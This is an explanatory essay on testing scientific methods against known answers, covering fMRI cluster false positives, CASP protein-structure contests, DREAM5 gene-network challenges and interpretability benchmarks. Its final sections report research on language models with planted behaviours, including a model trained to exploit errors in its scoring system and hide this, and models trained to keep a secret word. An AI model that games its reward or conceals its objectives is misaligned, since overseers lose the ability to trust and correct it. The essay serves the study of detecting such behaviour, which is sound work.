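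To find out why the packages failed, Eklund and colleagues measured how the correlation in the noise changed with distance. It followed the Gaussian curve closely over short distances but was much higher than the curve over long ones. This explains why the looser threshold, whose clusters extend further, did worse. The noise was also smoother in some parts of the brain than in others, and false clusters appeared most often in the smooth parts, especially the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain.

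They also looked at four datasets from people doing real tasks, where nobody knows the right answer. At the 0.01 threshold, clusters of about 400 voxels had p-values 10 to 100 times larger with the permutation test than with FSL's formulas. In one task, a cluster had a p-value of 0.018 with FSL's formulas, which most journals would accept as a finding, but 0.249 with the permutation test.

In an earlier study, the team had analysed 1,484 resting scans one person at a time with SPM and found false positives in up to 70 percent of cases. But most published fMRI studies draw conclusions about groups, and it had been unclear whether group analyses had the same problem.

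### The software bug and the 40,000 studies

While testing the packages, Eklund's team found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's simulator. The program handled the edges of its grid incorrectly after smoothing, so it underestimated how often large clusters occur by chance and set the size cutoffs too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015, a year before the paper came out.

Many news stories nevertheless presented the bug as the main discovery. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines, including one from *Wired* which said that a bug called 15 years of research into question. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, reran part of the study with and without the bug and found that it had added about 3 to 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate at the 0.01 threshold and 1 to 2 points at 0.001. SPM and FSL didn't have the bug and had similar error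 rates, so the bug can't have been the main cause.

In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, a letter to the journal, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) also objected that the paper's summary quoted the worst rate, 70 percent, out of thousands of combinations of settings. By that standard, they pointed out, the permutation test that the paper recommended had an error rate of "up to 40%". The complaint is fair, and the typical rates are more useful, but at 15 to 40 percent they are still three to eight times the nominal rate.

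The paper also said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. This well-known number was wrong, as it was roughly the count of all fMRI papers ever published. Nichols wrote that he regretted it in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), which gives the corrected wording that the results question "a number of fMRI studies" and mainly affect weakly significant findings. The journal first declined to publish the correction, saying that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed.

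Nichols also roughly estimated how many papers the problem affected. He started with 40,000 papers and assumed that 80 percent contained original data, 59 percent of those corrected for multiple comparisons, and 79 percent of those used clusters. That leaves about 15,000. Of these, 24 percent, or about 3,500 papers, used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. In 2018 the three researchers revised this to about 2,500 out of 23,000. Neither number is a count of false findings, because a strong effect would probably survive a better test.

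By the same estimate, about 13,000 papers hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons at all. Many researchers instead used a rule of thumb, accepting any cluster of at least 10 voxels that passed a threshold such as 0.001. Eklund's team tried this rule on the resting scans from Beijing, and it produced a false finding in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with every option except FLAME1.

Cox and colleagues trace that rule to a 2009 paper whose simulations suggested that 10 voxels and a threshold of 0.005 would give an error rate of about 5 percent. But the paper checked the rule on only one group of 32 people, with voxels measuring 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm. Ten of those voxels fill 612 mm³. In many later analyses, researchers kept the number at ten but used 2 mm voxels, which fill only 80 mm³ in total.

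### The threshold or the shape of the noise

Flandin and Friston (2017), two researchers closely connected with SPM, gave the most prominent defence of the existing methods in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*. They argued that cluster inference had failed only where theory predicted it would, because its formulas hold only for high thresholds and a p-value of 0.01 sets the threshold too low. When they repeated the two-group comparison on the Beijing scans with SPM at p = 0.001, they got acceptable error rates. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that if clusters contain more than one peak, the threshold is probably too low.

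Their practical advice is sound, but the low threshold can't be the whole explanation. AFNI counts clusters in simulated noise, so it doesn't use the approximations that break down at low thresholds, and its error rates at 0.01 were still far too high after its developers had fixed the bug. Cox and colleagues then changed only the shape of the simulated noise. In place of the Gaussian curve, they used

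a × exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r/c),

which adds a long tail. With a = 0.6, b = 5 mm and c = 12 mm, for example, the correlation at 20 mm is about 0.08 instead of 0.0003. They fitted the three numbers to each person's scan. At the 0.01 threshold, this lowered the false-positive rate much more than fixing the bug had. So the wrong shape was a large part of the problem.

Some false-positive rates were still too high with the new simulator, mainly for pretend tasks with long blocks of activity. Cox and colleagues think this is partly because slow fluctuations in the noise are smoother across the brain than fast ones, a difference that a single curve can't represent.

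Another reply concerned a setting that neither side had examined closely. Before a group analysis, software has to align everyone's brain scans to a common template, and the user chooses the voxel size of the aligned images. Eklund's team had used 2 mm, the default in SPM and FSL, while Flandin and Friston had used 3 mm. In a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) resampled 47 resting scans with original voxels of 3 × 3 × 4 mm to different sizes. SPM's corrected p-values fell as the voxels got smaller. In their example, using the smallest size cut the p-values by more than half on average.

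Resampling creates more voxels without adding measurements, so it shouldn't make a finding more convincing. Mueller and colleagues worried that researchers might keep reducing the voxel size until a result became significant. Their study followed p-values in one set of scans and didn't measure false-positive rates over many random groups, so we can't tell from it how much of Flandin and Friston's better result came from the larger voxels. Their results do mean that a threshold of 0.001 doesn't by itself guarantee a 5 percent error rate.

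A stricter final test does not solve the problem either. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols ran 18,000 single-group analyses with FSL's ordinary method at the 0.001 threshold, and lowered the target error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. The number of false positives should have fallen by 80 percent but fell by only about 31 percent.

### Are people at rest a fair null?

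Slotnick's 2017 editorial, *Resting-state fMRI data reflects default network activity rather than null data*, objects to treating resting scans as free of any effect, because a resting brain is still active. The default network is a set of regions that tend to be active together when people aren't doing a task. It includes the posterior cingulate, where false clusters were most common. On this view, some of the "false" positives reflected real brain activity.

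Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*. They agreed that resting scans contain a lot of structure, but argued that scans of people doing tasks contain the same kind of background activity, and that the software should be able to handle it.

Whether Slotnick's objection can explain the false positives depends on the test. It can't explain those found when the researchers randomly divided healthy volunteers from one place into two groups. Activity that all the volunteers shared cancels out in that comparison, and any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. The packages still reported too many differences at the 0.01 threshold.

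Tests of a single group are more vulnerable, because they check whether the average response is zero. Flandin and Friston pointed out that everyone in the original study had the same pretend schedule. If something happened at the same time in every scan, such as the signal settling after the scanner started, it could line up with the schedule and produce a real average effect. They noted that even the permutation test had failed in some of these cases, and concluded that the data in those cases weren't truly null.

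Eklund and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two new schedules. In both, they compared two pretend tasks, with longer rests in between, and in one, each person had a different random order and timing. The false-positive rates didn't fall, so the shared schedule wasn't the main problem. With random timing, the rates were, if anything, slightly higher.

Eklund and colleagues did, however, find something in the scans that violated the null. In the Oulu data in particular, many people had apparent activity near the large vein that runs along the top of the brain. The Oulu voxels were about twice the volume of the Beijing ones, which makes a scan more sensitive to pulse and breathing. The researchers cleaned the data with a program that splits each scan into components and removes those that a classifier recognises as noise. This cleaning, combined with a test for both increases and decreases,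 brought the permutation test's false positive rate close to 5 percent in Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the classifier on hand-labelled components from ten local scans. The same cleaning did not bring the rate for FSL's ordinary formulas down to 5 percent. One would expect this failure if those formulas also relied on wrong assumptions about the noise.

Resting scans can also make a method look too good. FLAME1, the FSL option with unusually low error rates, estimates how much people differ in their response to a task. Nobody responds to a pretend task, so the true value is zero. FLAME1's estimates can't be negative, so any error makes them too high, and the method then reports fewer false positives than expected. Eklund's team also compared random groups of people who had done a real task, so that everyone had a response but the groups didn't differ on average.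 On those data, FLAME1 gave as many false positives as FSL's ordinary method. Its rates were low on resting scans because people's true responses didn't vary, but in most real studies they do.

This limit applies to null data in general, including the randomised networks that interpretability researchers use, because a method's false-positive rate depends on other properties of the data besides the absence of an effect.

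### Changes in practice

AFNI's developers adopted the long-tailed noise model and later added a permutation test that takes its noise from the study's own data. When Cox and colleagues repeated the resting-scan experiment, the permutation test's error rates stayed close to 5 percent at every threshold up to 0.01. Researchers can now run permutation tests with all three packages. Cox and colleagues doubt that such tests will work for some complicated study designs, but Eklund and colleagues say the tests can handle almost any regression model with independent errors.

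Researchers changed their habits more slowly than developers changed the software. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 task-based fMRI papers from 2017. By then, the basic mistake in the salmon analysis, failing to correct for multiple comparisons, had become rare. Almost 96 percent of the papers made the correction, compared with 59 percent in a survey of papers from 2007 to 2012.

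The problem with clusters remained. Of the 270 papers that used cluster inference, 53 percent had a threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from about 61 percent in papers from 2010 and 2011. Only six of them used permutation tests. Default settings seem to have mattered a great deal: 71 percent of SPM users met the 0.001 standard, which was SPM's default, compared with only 23 percent of FSL users, whose default was 0.01. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, about a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, so many of the analyses were probably older than the advice.

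Most published studies didn't archive their full data, so nobody can determine which findings were false. Eklund and colleagues suggest that readers of older papers be most sceptical of uncorrected results and of clusters at the 0.01 threshold that only just reached significance. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 are more likely to remain significant if reanalysed.

Some later work uses real scans to measure the opposite error, missed effects. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* (2022) repeatedly drew smaller groups from about 1,000 people who had done seven tasks, and checked how often each method found effects in the connections between brain regions. Only tests of whole networks or the whole brain met the conventional target of detecting an average effect 80 percent of the time. Tests of single connections and clusters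 fell more than 20 percentage points short.

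## Protein structure prediction: blind tests on unpublished experimental results

Scans of people at rest gave brain imaging researchers real data with a known answer, but that answer was always "no effect". Since 1994, protein researchers have had a better test in CASP, a recurring contest that collects predictions before anyone publishes the full structures found by laboratory experiments. For most of its history, CASP mainly showed that prediction methods didn't work very well, which made its results more believable when one finally did.

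### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to read, but finding the shape usually requires growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, or combining many electron microscope images of frozen molecules. Either method can take years and still fail. Because the sequence determines the shape, a program could in principle predict the shape from the sequence.

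Around 1990 several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that the methods did much worse in practice, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded by starting CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since.

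In each round, experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved but not released, or expect to solve soon. The organisers publish only the sequences. Research groups then typically have three weeks to send in their models, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which team each group number belongs to. Assessors can't enter the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026).

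For some targets, predictors can use the public structure of a related protein as a template, but other targets have no such relative. CASP deliberately favours difficult proteins, so most of its targets are harder to predict than the average new structure.

### A worked example of the GDT score

CASP's main score is the GDT (global distance test). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position, in ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre). They then average the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å.

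Take a chain of ten amino acids. In model A, the errors are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 3.0, 3.5, 6.0 and 20 Å. In model B, every amino acid is off by 6.8 Å.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 Å | 40% | 0% |
| Within 2 Å | 60% | 0% |
| Within 4 Å | 80% | 0% |
| Within 8 Å | 90% | 100% |
| GDT | 67.5 | 25 |
| Root-mean-square error | 6.8 Å | 6.8 Å |

The two models are equally bad by root-mean-square error, because squaring gives A's one very large error so much weight. A gets credit under GDT for the part it got right. If A's last amino acid were 40 Å away instead of 20, its root-mean-square error would nearly double, but its GDT wouldn't change.

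Very roughly, a score of 20 means the model is random, 50 means the chain follows the right overall path, and scores above 80 mean the details are increasingly correct. Lupas and colleagues put the accuracy of experimental structures above 95.

### Slow progress, then AlphaFold

In the first round, predictions for targets without a template were essentially random. Even with a template, groups struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template itself. After the second round, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores improved until 2002, mostly because better search tools found more distant relatives to use as templates, and then changed little until 2016.

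An old idea about evolution eventually helped. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across related proteins are probably neighbours. For years, statistical methods couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect correlations. Better methods arrived around 2010, and from 2017 neural networks used the correlations to estimate distances. In 2018 the best models for hard targets scored over 60, up from about 40. AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, won that year, although it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

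Its successor, AlphaFold2, reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best model was below 60. Lupas and colleagues describe 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures, which slightly overstates the result by their own scale.

The scores were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory, which was also assessing, suggested a test using a membrane protein. The laboratory had had X-ray data from the protein for almost a decade but couldn't determine its structure, because such data lack part of the necessary information. An accurate enough model can supply the missing part. Nobody knew the structure yet, so it couldn't have been leaked. AlphaFold2's model, which later scored about 80, let the laboratory solve the structure easily. The next best models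 scored about 55 and had too many local errors to be good starting points.

This checked the score as well as the entrant. The difference between 55 and 80 mattered a great deal for at least one practical purpose.

### What is easy now and what still fails

CASP's organisers reviewed the 2024 round, CASP16, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026). CASP16 had 101 targets from 56 experimental groups. Accuracy for single proteins had hardly changed since 2022, probably because most predictions already agreed with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allowed. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that, for every target, at least one group predicted the basic fold correctly. The lower scores were mostly for large proteins. In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's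 *groups analysis*, the four highest-ranked groups have average scores between 87.1 and 87.6, so their order means little.

Complexes of several proteins are harder to predict than single proteins. The best models averaged about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the proteins, after a large jump in 2022. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because evolution leaves no matching mutations across the interface. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 percent of the complexes were very challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

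RNA molecules also fold, but deep learning did no better on them than traditional methods. Both did very poorly without a template. In one typical case, the closest model had nearly all the standard base pairs but none of the six non-standard ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training.

The organisers designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around these failures and gave immune complexes their own category. The conference was held in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. They give rankings but no accuracy levels. A team can come first on immune complexes and still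 get most of them wrong, so we can't tell from the report whether immune complexes have become easier to predict.

### Why people trust the scores, and how far

CASP works partly because it hides the answers, which prevents postdiction. It also uses real molecules as targets, so a method can't score well by exploiting a simulator's quirks. Outside assessors choose the measures, so entrants can't pick whichever one makes their method look best. Each round brings new targets, so a lucky result is unlikely to last, and assessors keep the old measures where they can, which makes a lack of progress visible. Because CASP had reported little progress for fourteen years, it was also in a good position to report a breakthrough.

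The experimental structures used to score predictions also contain errors. In 2024, an assessor compared predictions with the raw microscope data and suggested possible corrections to three experimental structures. Predictions also agree less well with structures found by nuclear magnetic resonance, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say nobody fully understands why. Now that prediction methods are this accurate, a small disagreement no longer shows whether the prediction or the experimental structure is wrong.

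CASP also has a selection effect because it can use only structures that someone has solved. Predictions for membrane proteins, for example, scored as well as those for other proteins over the last three rounds, but that result is based on only 15 test units. Proteins that never settle into one shape don't have a single structure to compare predictions with.

The largest gap is between a good score and a useful prediction. Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, and chemists want to know where and how strongly they bind. In 2024 CASP obtained unpublished binding data from two drug companies. AlphaFold3, a later version that the organisers ran as a control, placed the molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å. Computational researchers usually count any error under 2.5 Å as a success, but a chemist choosing the next compound to make probably needs the error to be within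 about 1 Å, which roughly half the predictions achieved.

Even this was a fairly easy test, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the public database already contained fragments of many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which performance fell sharply on novel complexes. Predictions of binding strength were worse. Their rank correlation with the measurements (Kendall's τ) was 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered about 71 percent of pairs of compounds correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Entrants did no better after they received the experimental structures, so even a perfect structure prediction wouldn't have solved this problem for them.

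*New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes the release of 717 new structures of proteins with bound molecules, which researchers can use for more demanding tests of predictions of such structures.

### DREAM5: hidden answers, but partly simulated data

The DREAM challenges, which began in 2006, extended blind assessment to gene networks. In DREAM5, whose results Marbach and colleagues published in 2012, entrants received measurements of gene activity and had to work out which genes regulate which others. They didn't see the reference networks used for scoring.

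The challenge used three networks for scoring. Two came from real organisms, the bacterium *E. coli* (4,511 genes) and yeast (5,950 genes), with reference networks drawn mainly from curated databases. The third had 1,643 genes and simulated data. *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks* explains that the organisers took its structure from part of the real *E. coli* network and simulated the measurements with a program called GeneNetWeaver. For an earlier round, *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* describes simulating gene activity with differential equations and adding a little Gaussian noise.

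*Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* later tested a range of methods on all three. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of a method's predicted links that are correct, averaged as more predictions are accepted. Higher values are better.

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENNET | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
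| PORTIA | 0.383 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| TIGRESS | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| GENIE3 (winner of the original challenge) | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| PLSNET | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| ARACNe-AP | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

The chance level of this score depends on how many of the possible links are real, so it isn't strictly comparable across networks. The AUC, the probability of rating a real link above a non-link, doesn't have that problem, and it shows much the same pattern. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50, and GENIE3's was 0.81 on the simulated data, 0.62 on *E. coli* and 0.52 on yeast.

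The ranking also changed, with ENNET first on the simulated network but fifth of these six on *E. coli*. ENNET still got the highest overall score because DREAM5's formula combines p-values, and the simulated network added a very large amount to ENNET's total. Anyone choosing by that total alone would have picked a method that did poorly on *E. coli*.

Combining the entries didn't remove the gap. *ComHub* pooled the predictions of all 35 methods in the challenge to estimate how many genes each regulator controls. The estimates correlated with the reference at 0.71 for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*.

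Some of the drop may come from the references. Databases list only the links that biologists have found, so a method loses points for correctly predicting an unknown one. But secrecy can't explain or repair the difference, since the answers were equally hidden on all three networks. Even copying the wiring from a real bacterium wasn't enough to make the simulated test representative. What DREAM5 got right was to put simulated and real data side by side, which let everyone see the gap. (The fastMRI challenge used real scans and hidden answers, and entrants could still gain points by reproducing irrelevant background noise.)

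### What a blind test of interpretability would need

Crystallographers can measure a protein's shape without relying on anyone's prediction, but no instrument can independently measure the algorithm inside a trained network.

Researchers can plant an answer by training a network to follow a known algorithm, as was done for InterpBench. A contest on such networks would still resemble the simulated part of DREAM5, even if it hid the algorithms, used outside judges and ran every year. The same concern applies to a blind auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and others look for it. Researchers are already able to organise a contest in this field. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide comparison with separate tracks for finding circuits and for locating the variables a model uses.

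The alternative is to score an explanation's predictions. CASP does something similar for molecules without a single shape. In 2024 entrants could submit up to 1,000 conformations of a short, flexible link between two parts of a protein. Assessors calculated the measurements that two kinds of experiment would produce if the molecule moved that way, and compared them with the actual measurements. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds, and the submissions that best fitted one did not rank highly on the other.

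Entrants could commit to predictions about how a network will respond to inputs that nobody has tried, or what will change when someone disables a certain component. Outsiders would then run the network and check the predictions. Each round should use new networks, chosen from those that people actually use. The test would also need a baseline that uses only the network's inputs and outputs, because if it predicts equally well, looking inside has added nothing. Even a method that beats this baseline may give the wrong explanation, since different explanations can imply the same behaviour. Testing several kinds of prediction would make that less likely, much as the second experiment did for the flexible link.

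### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A contest held in 2026 comes fairly close to this. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue that existing interpretability benchmarks, including InterpBench, are too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. Their contest uses language models entered in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition on very hard mathematics problems.

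An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solved it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The program has to predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. The organisers can check the predictions because they have rewritten the solutions as short programs. For example, one problem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of one segment. Its solution program accepts other side lengths, so the organisers can use it to produce any number of new versions with known answers. If the model gets most of the changed versions wrong, the correct label is "not robust". The organisers leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

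The organisers planned to use 150 problems for development and keep 30 for the hidden test. With at least eight models, the hidden test would have about 240 cases. Entries run on the organisers' computers without internet access, and the score is the percentage of correct labels. One track includes models of any size, and the other is limited to models below 10 billion parameters, which suits methods that need a lot of compute, such as sparse autoencoders.

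Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on one model, where guessing would get 50 percent accuracy. A probe on the model's activations reached 58 percent (±7.5), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69 percent (±10). Neither result is much evidence of how the model solves a problem, and the confidence classifier may only detect that the model is unsure.

The labels come from measurements of what real models do, which is an advance on planted circuits. But the score measures how well a method predicts a model's behavior, not how well it explains it. The rules allow any statistics about a model's outputs, and they don't clearly rule out a program that rewrites the problem and runs the model again, which would be a sensible way to test robustness but wouldn't be interpretability.

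The choice of models may also create a shortcut. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes a simpler design than the paper's, with one robust and one "spurious" model for each problem. If the same two models kept appearing in the same roles, a program would only have to recognise which one it had been given. The larger set of models in the paper weakens this shortcut, but doesn't remove it if some models are robust much more often than others. A baseline given only the model's name and the text of the problem would show how much accuracy the shortcut can provide. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model, which should help, because the name can't distinguish between cases that all involve the same model.

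According to the paper's schedule, the final leaderboard was due on 1 December 2026, with a workshop on 11 or 12 December, but no final ranking appears to be public as of 5 December. Small differences in accuracy on the leaderboard won't mean much, because with 240 cases, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way. The real margin is probably wider because the cases come from only 30 problems.

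## Language models with planted behaviours: how the training recipe changes the score

The AIMO contest concerns behaviour that language models already have. Most tests of interpretability methods on language models use model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour. Researchers can plant the same behaviour in several ways, and the choice strongly affects how easily a method finds it. Szablewski and colleagues trained five versions of a small model to bring up submarines in 75 to 81 percent of their answers on military topics. One simple method put 69 percent of its probability on submarine-related words for one version and 3 percent for another.

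### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished chat model a little further on data about one subject. They call this narrow fine-tuning. In transcript distillation, the data are chats in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the data are invented articles that describe it, such as baking guides that recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the data are pairs of answers to the same question, and training makes the answer that shows the behaviour more likely relative to the other.

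Many of the methods under test start from an activation difference. Researchers run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compute, for each position j in the text,

δ_j = average of (activation after − activation before).

Effects of particular texts mostly cancel in the average, which leaves whatever fine-tuning changed in all of them. There are three common ways to interpret the result:

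- **Logit lens.** A language model ends with a matrix that turns its last activations into a probability for every possible next word. Researchers apply this matrix to an earlier activation, or to the difference, and check whether the likeliest words relate to the behaviour.
- **Steering.** They add the difference to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. A second language model reads the answers and guesses the behaviour, and a third, which has the correct answer, grades the guess.
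- **Activation oracle.** This is a language model trained to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the oracles in *Activation Oracles* on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and the task of predicting nearby text. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models. An oracle's score can still be misleading, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that alone (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). A fair test therefore needs texts that don't reveal the behaviour.

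### Encouraging early results

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and trained it not to admit this. They asked four teams to find the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The test was blind for the teams, and the researchers knew the correct answer. But it covered only one model, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer.

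Experiments on models with a secret word allow more repetitions. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 copies of a 9-billion-parameter model to give hints about a word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data. The researchers tried each method on ten prompts per model and counted a success if the method found the word at least once. With five guesses per prompt, the logit lens succeeded on 75 percent of the models and a sparse autoencoder on 55 percent. Prompts written to trick the model into revealing the word succeeded on 17.5 percent.

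Another language model that just read the hints succeeded on 95 percent, with one guess per prompt. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably doubt that this would work on a model hiding an objective, since such a model wouldn't give hints. But on these models, the interpretability methods did worse than a baseline that didn't use the models' internals.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat data when training a later set of secret-keeping models (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025), because training on a small, narrow dataset might make interpretability methods "unrealistically effective". On secret-word models of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompts and the way of guessing had also changed, so we can't tell how much of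 the difference from the first study came from the added data.

### Traces on unrelated text

Chat data was added because of a finding by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some kept a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats. For each model, they averaged the activation differences over the first five positions of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour.

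The subject of the fine-tuning was still easy to recognise. When the cat model was steered with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

A GPT-5 agent then received the results and tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With the activation differences and five questions to the model, it identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. Without any questions, it did so for 82 percent. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the subject for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

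Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking regardless of the text it is given. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the difference with its value from before fine-tuning. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

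Like varsortability in simulated causal data, the trace may be an artifact of how researchers made the test. Sorting variables by variance involves no causal reasoning, though, whereas a method that detects the trace has correctly found something inside the model organism. Even so, the method's score may not transfer to a model that acquired a behaviour during broad training.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data seemed to offer a remedy. When Minder and colleagues added just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the traces weakened considerably, and with 40,000 added texts the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. But some models also learned the false facts less well. In one Llama model, the smallest addition removed both the trace and some of the planted knowledge. The traces may therefore have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

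### Seven recipes at equal strength

Szablewski and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the training recipe from the effect of the behaviour's strength. They planted three harmless behaviours: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines. They used six recipes: transcripts, documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

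In the seventh recipe, Szablewski and colleagues built the behaviour into normal post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. All the training data for OLMo 2, a model with about 1 billion parameters, is public, so they could repeat its original DPO stage with less than 2.5 percent of the 378,301 answer pairs changed or added. They also applied all seven recipes to a Gemma 3 model of the same size, but there they had to add the DPO stage to a finished model, which imitates normal training less closely. They trained 61 models in total, including 14 repeat runs and five models trained on regenerated data.

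They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, nearly all within six percentage points of the integrated version. They also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared elsewhere, and that a language model could almost never guess them from ordinary answers to unrelated questions. The submarine models trained on documents failed this last check, so the main results leave them out.

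The table shows logit lens results for OLMo, using the activation difference and the best of three layers. Each number is the share of probability on words related to the behaviour.

| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
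| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

The team estimated how much of this was noise by using the judge for one behaviour to score models trained on another. Many of the small values for cakes and Italian food are within the noise, so differences between them mean little. The submarine results are much clearer. The integrated version mentioned submarines slightly more often than the version trained on unmixed transcripts (80.5 against 75.2 percent) but scored 20 times lower.

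Integrated versions were also among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering, for all three behaviours and both base models. No other recipe was consistently easy or hard. Transcripts gave the highest logit lens score for submarines, and documents gave the highest for cake facts. The recipes ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but their order differed substantially between the two models for cake facts.

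Chance in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. The team retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and scores mostly changed far less than they did between recipes. But the methods generally did poorly on the cake models, which left less room for scores to vary. Submarine models also got lower logit lens and steering scores when trained on newly generated examples than when trained on examples adapted from existing datasets.

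All these scores depended heavily on comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. Without that comparison, the logit lens score for the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts fell from 68.7 percent to about 0.02 percent. A developer will usually have earlier versions of its own model, but if a behaviour develops gradually alongside everything else the model learns, no single comparison will isolate it.

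### Students and mixed data

Distillation made the behaviours even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues used each trained model as a teacher, collecting its answers to relevant prompts and training a clean model of the other type on them. They made 96 students, some from teachers that had only been instructed to show the behaviour, and reported results for 87. They again matched how often the behaviour appeared.

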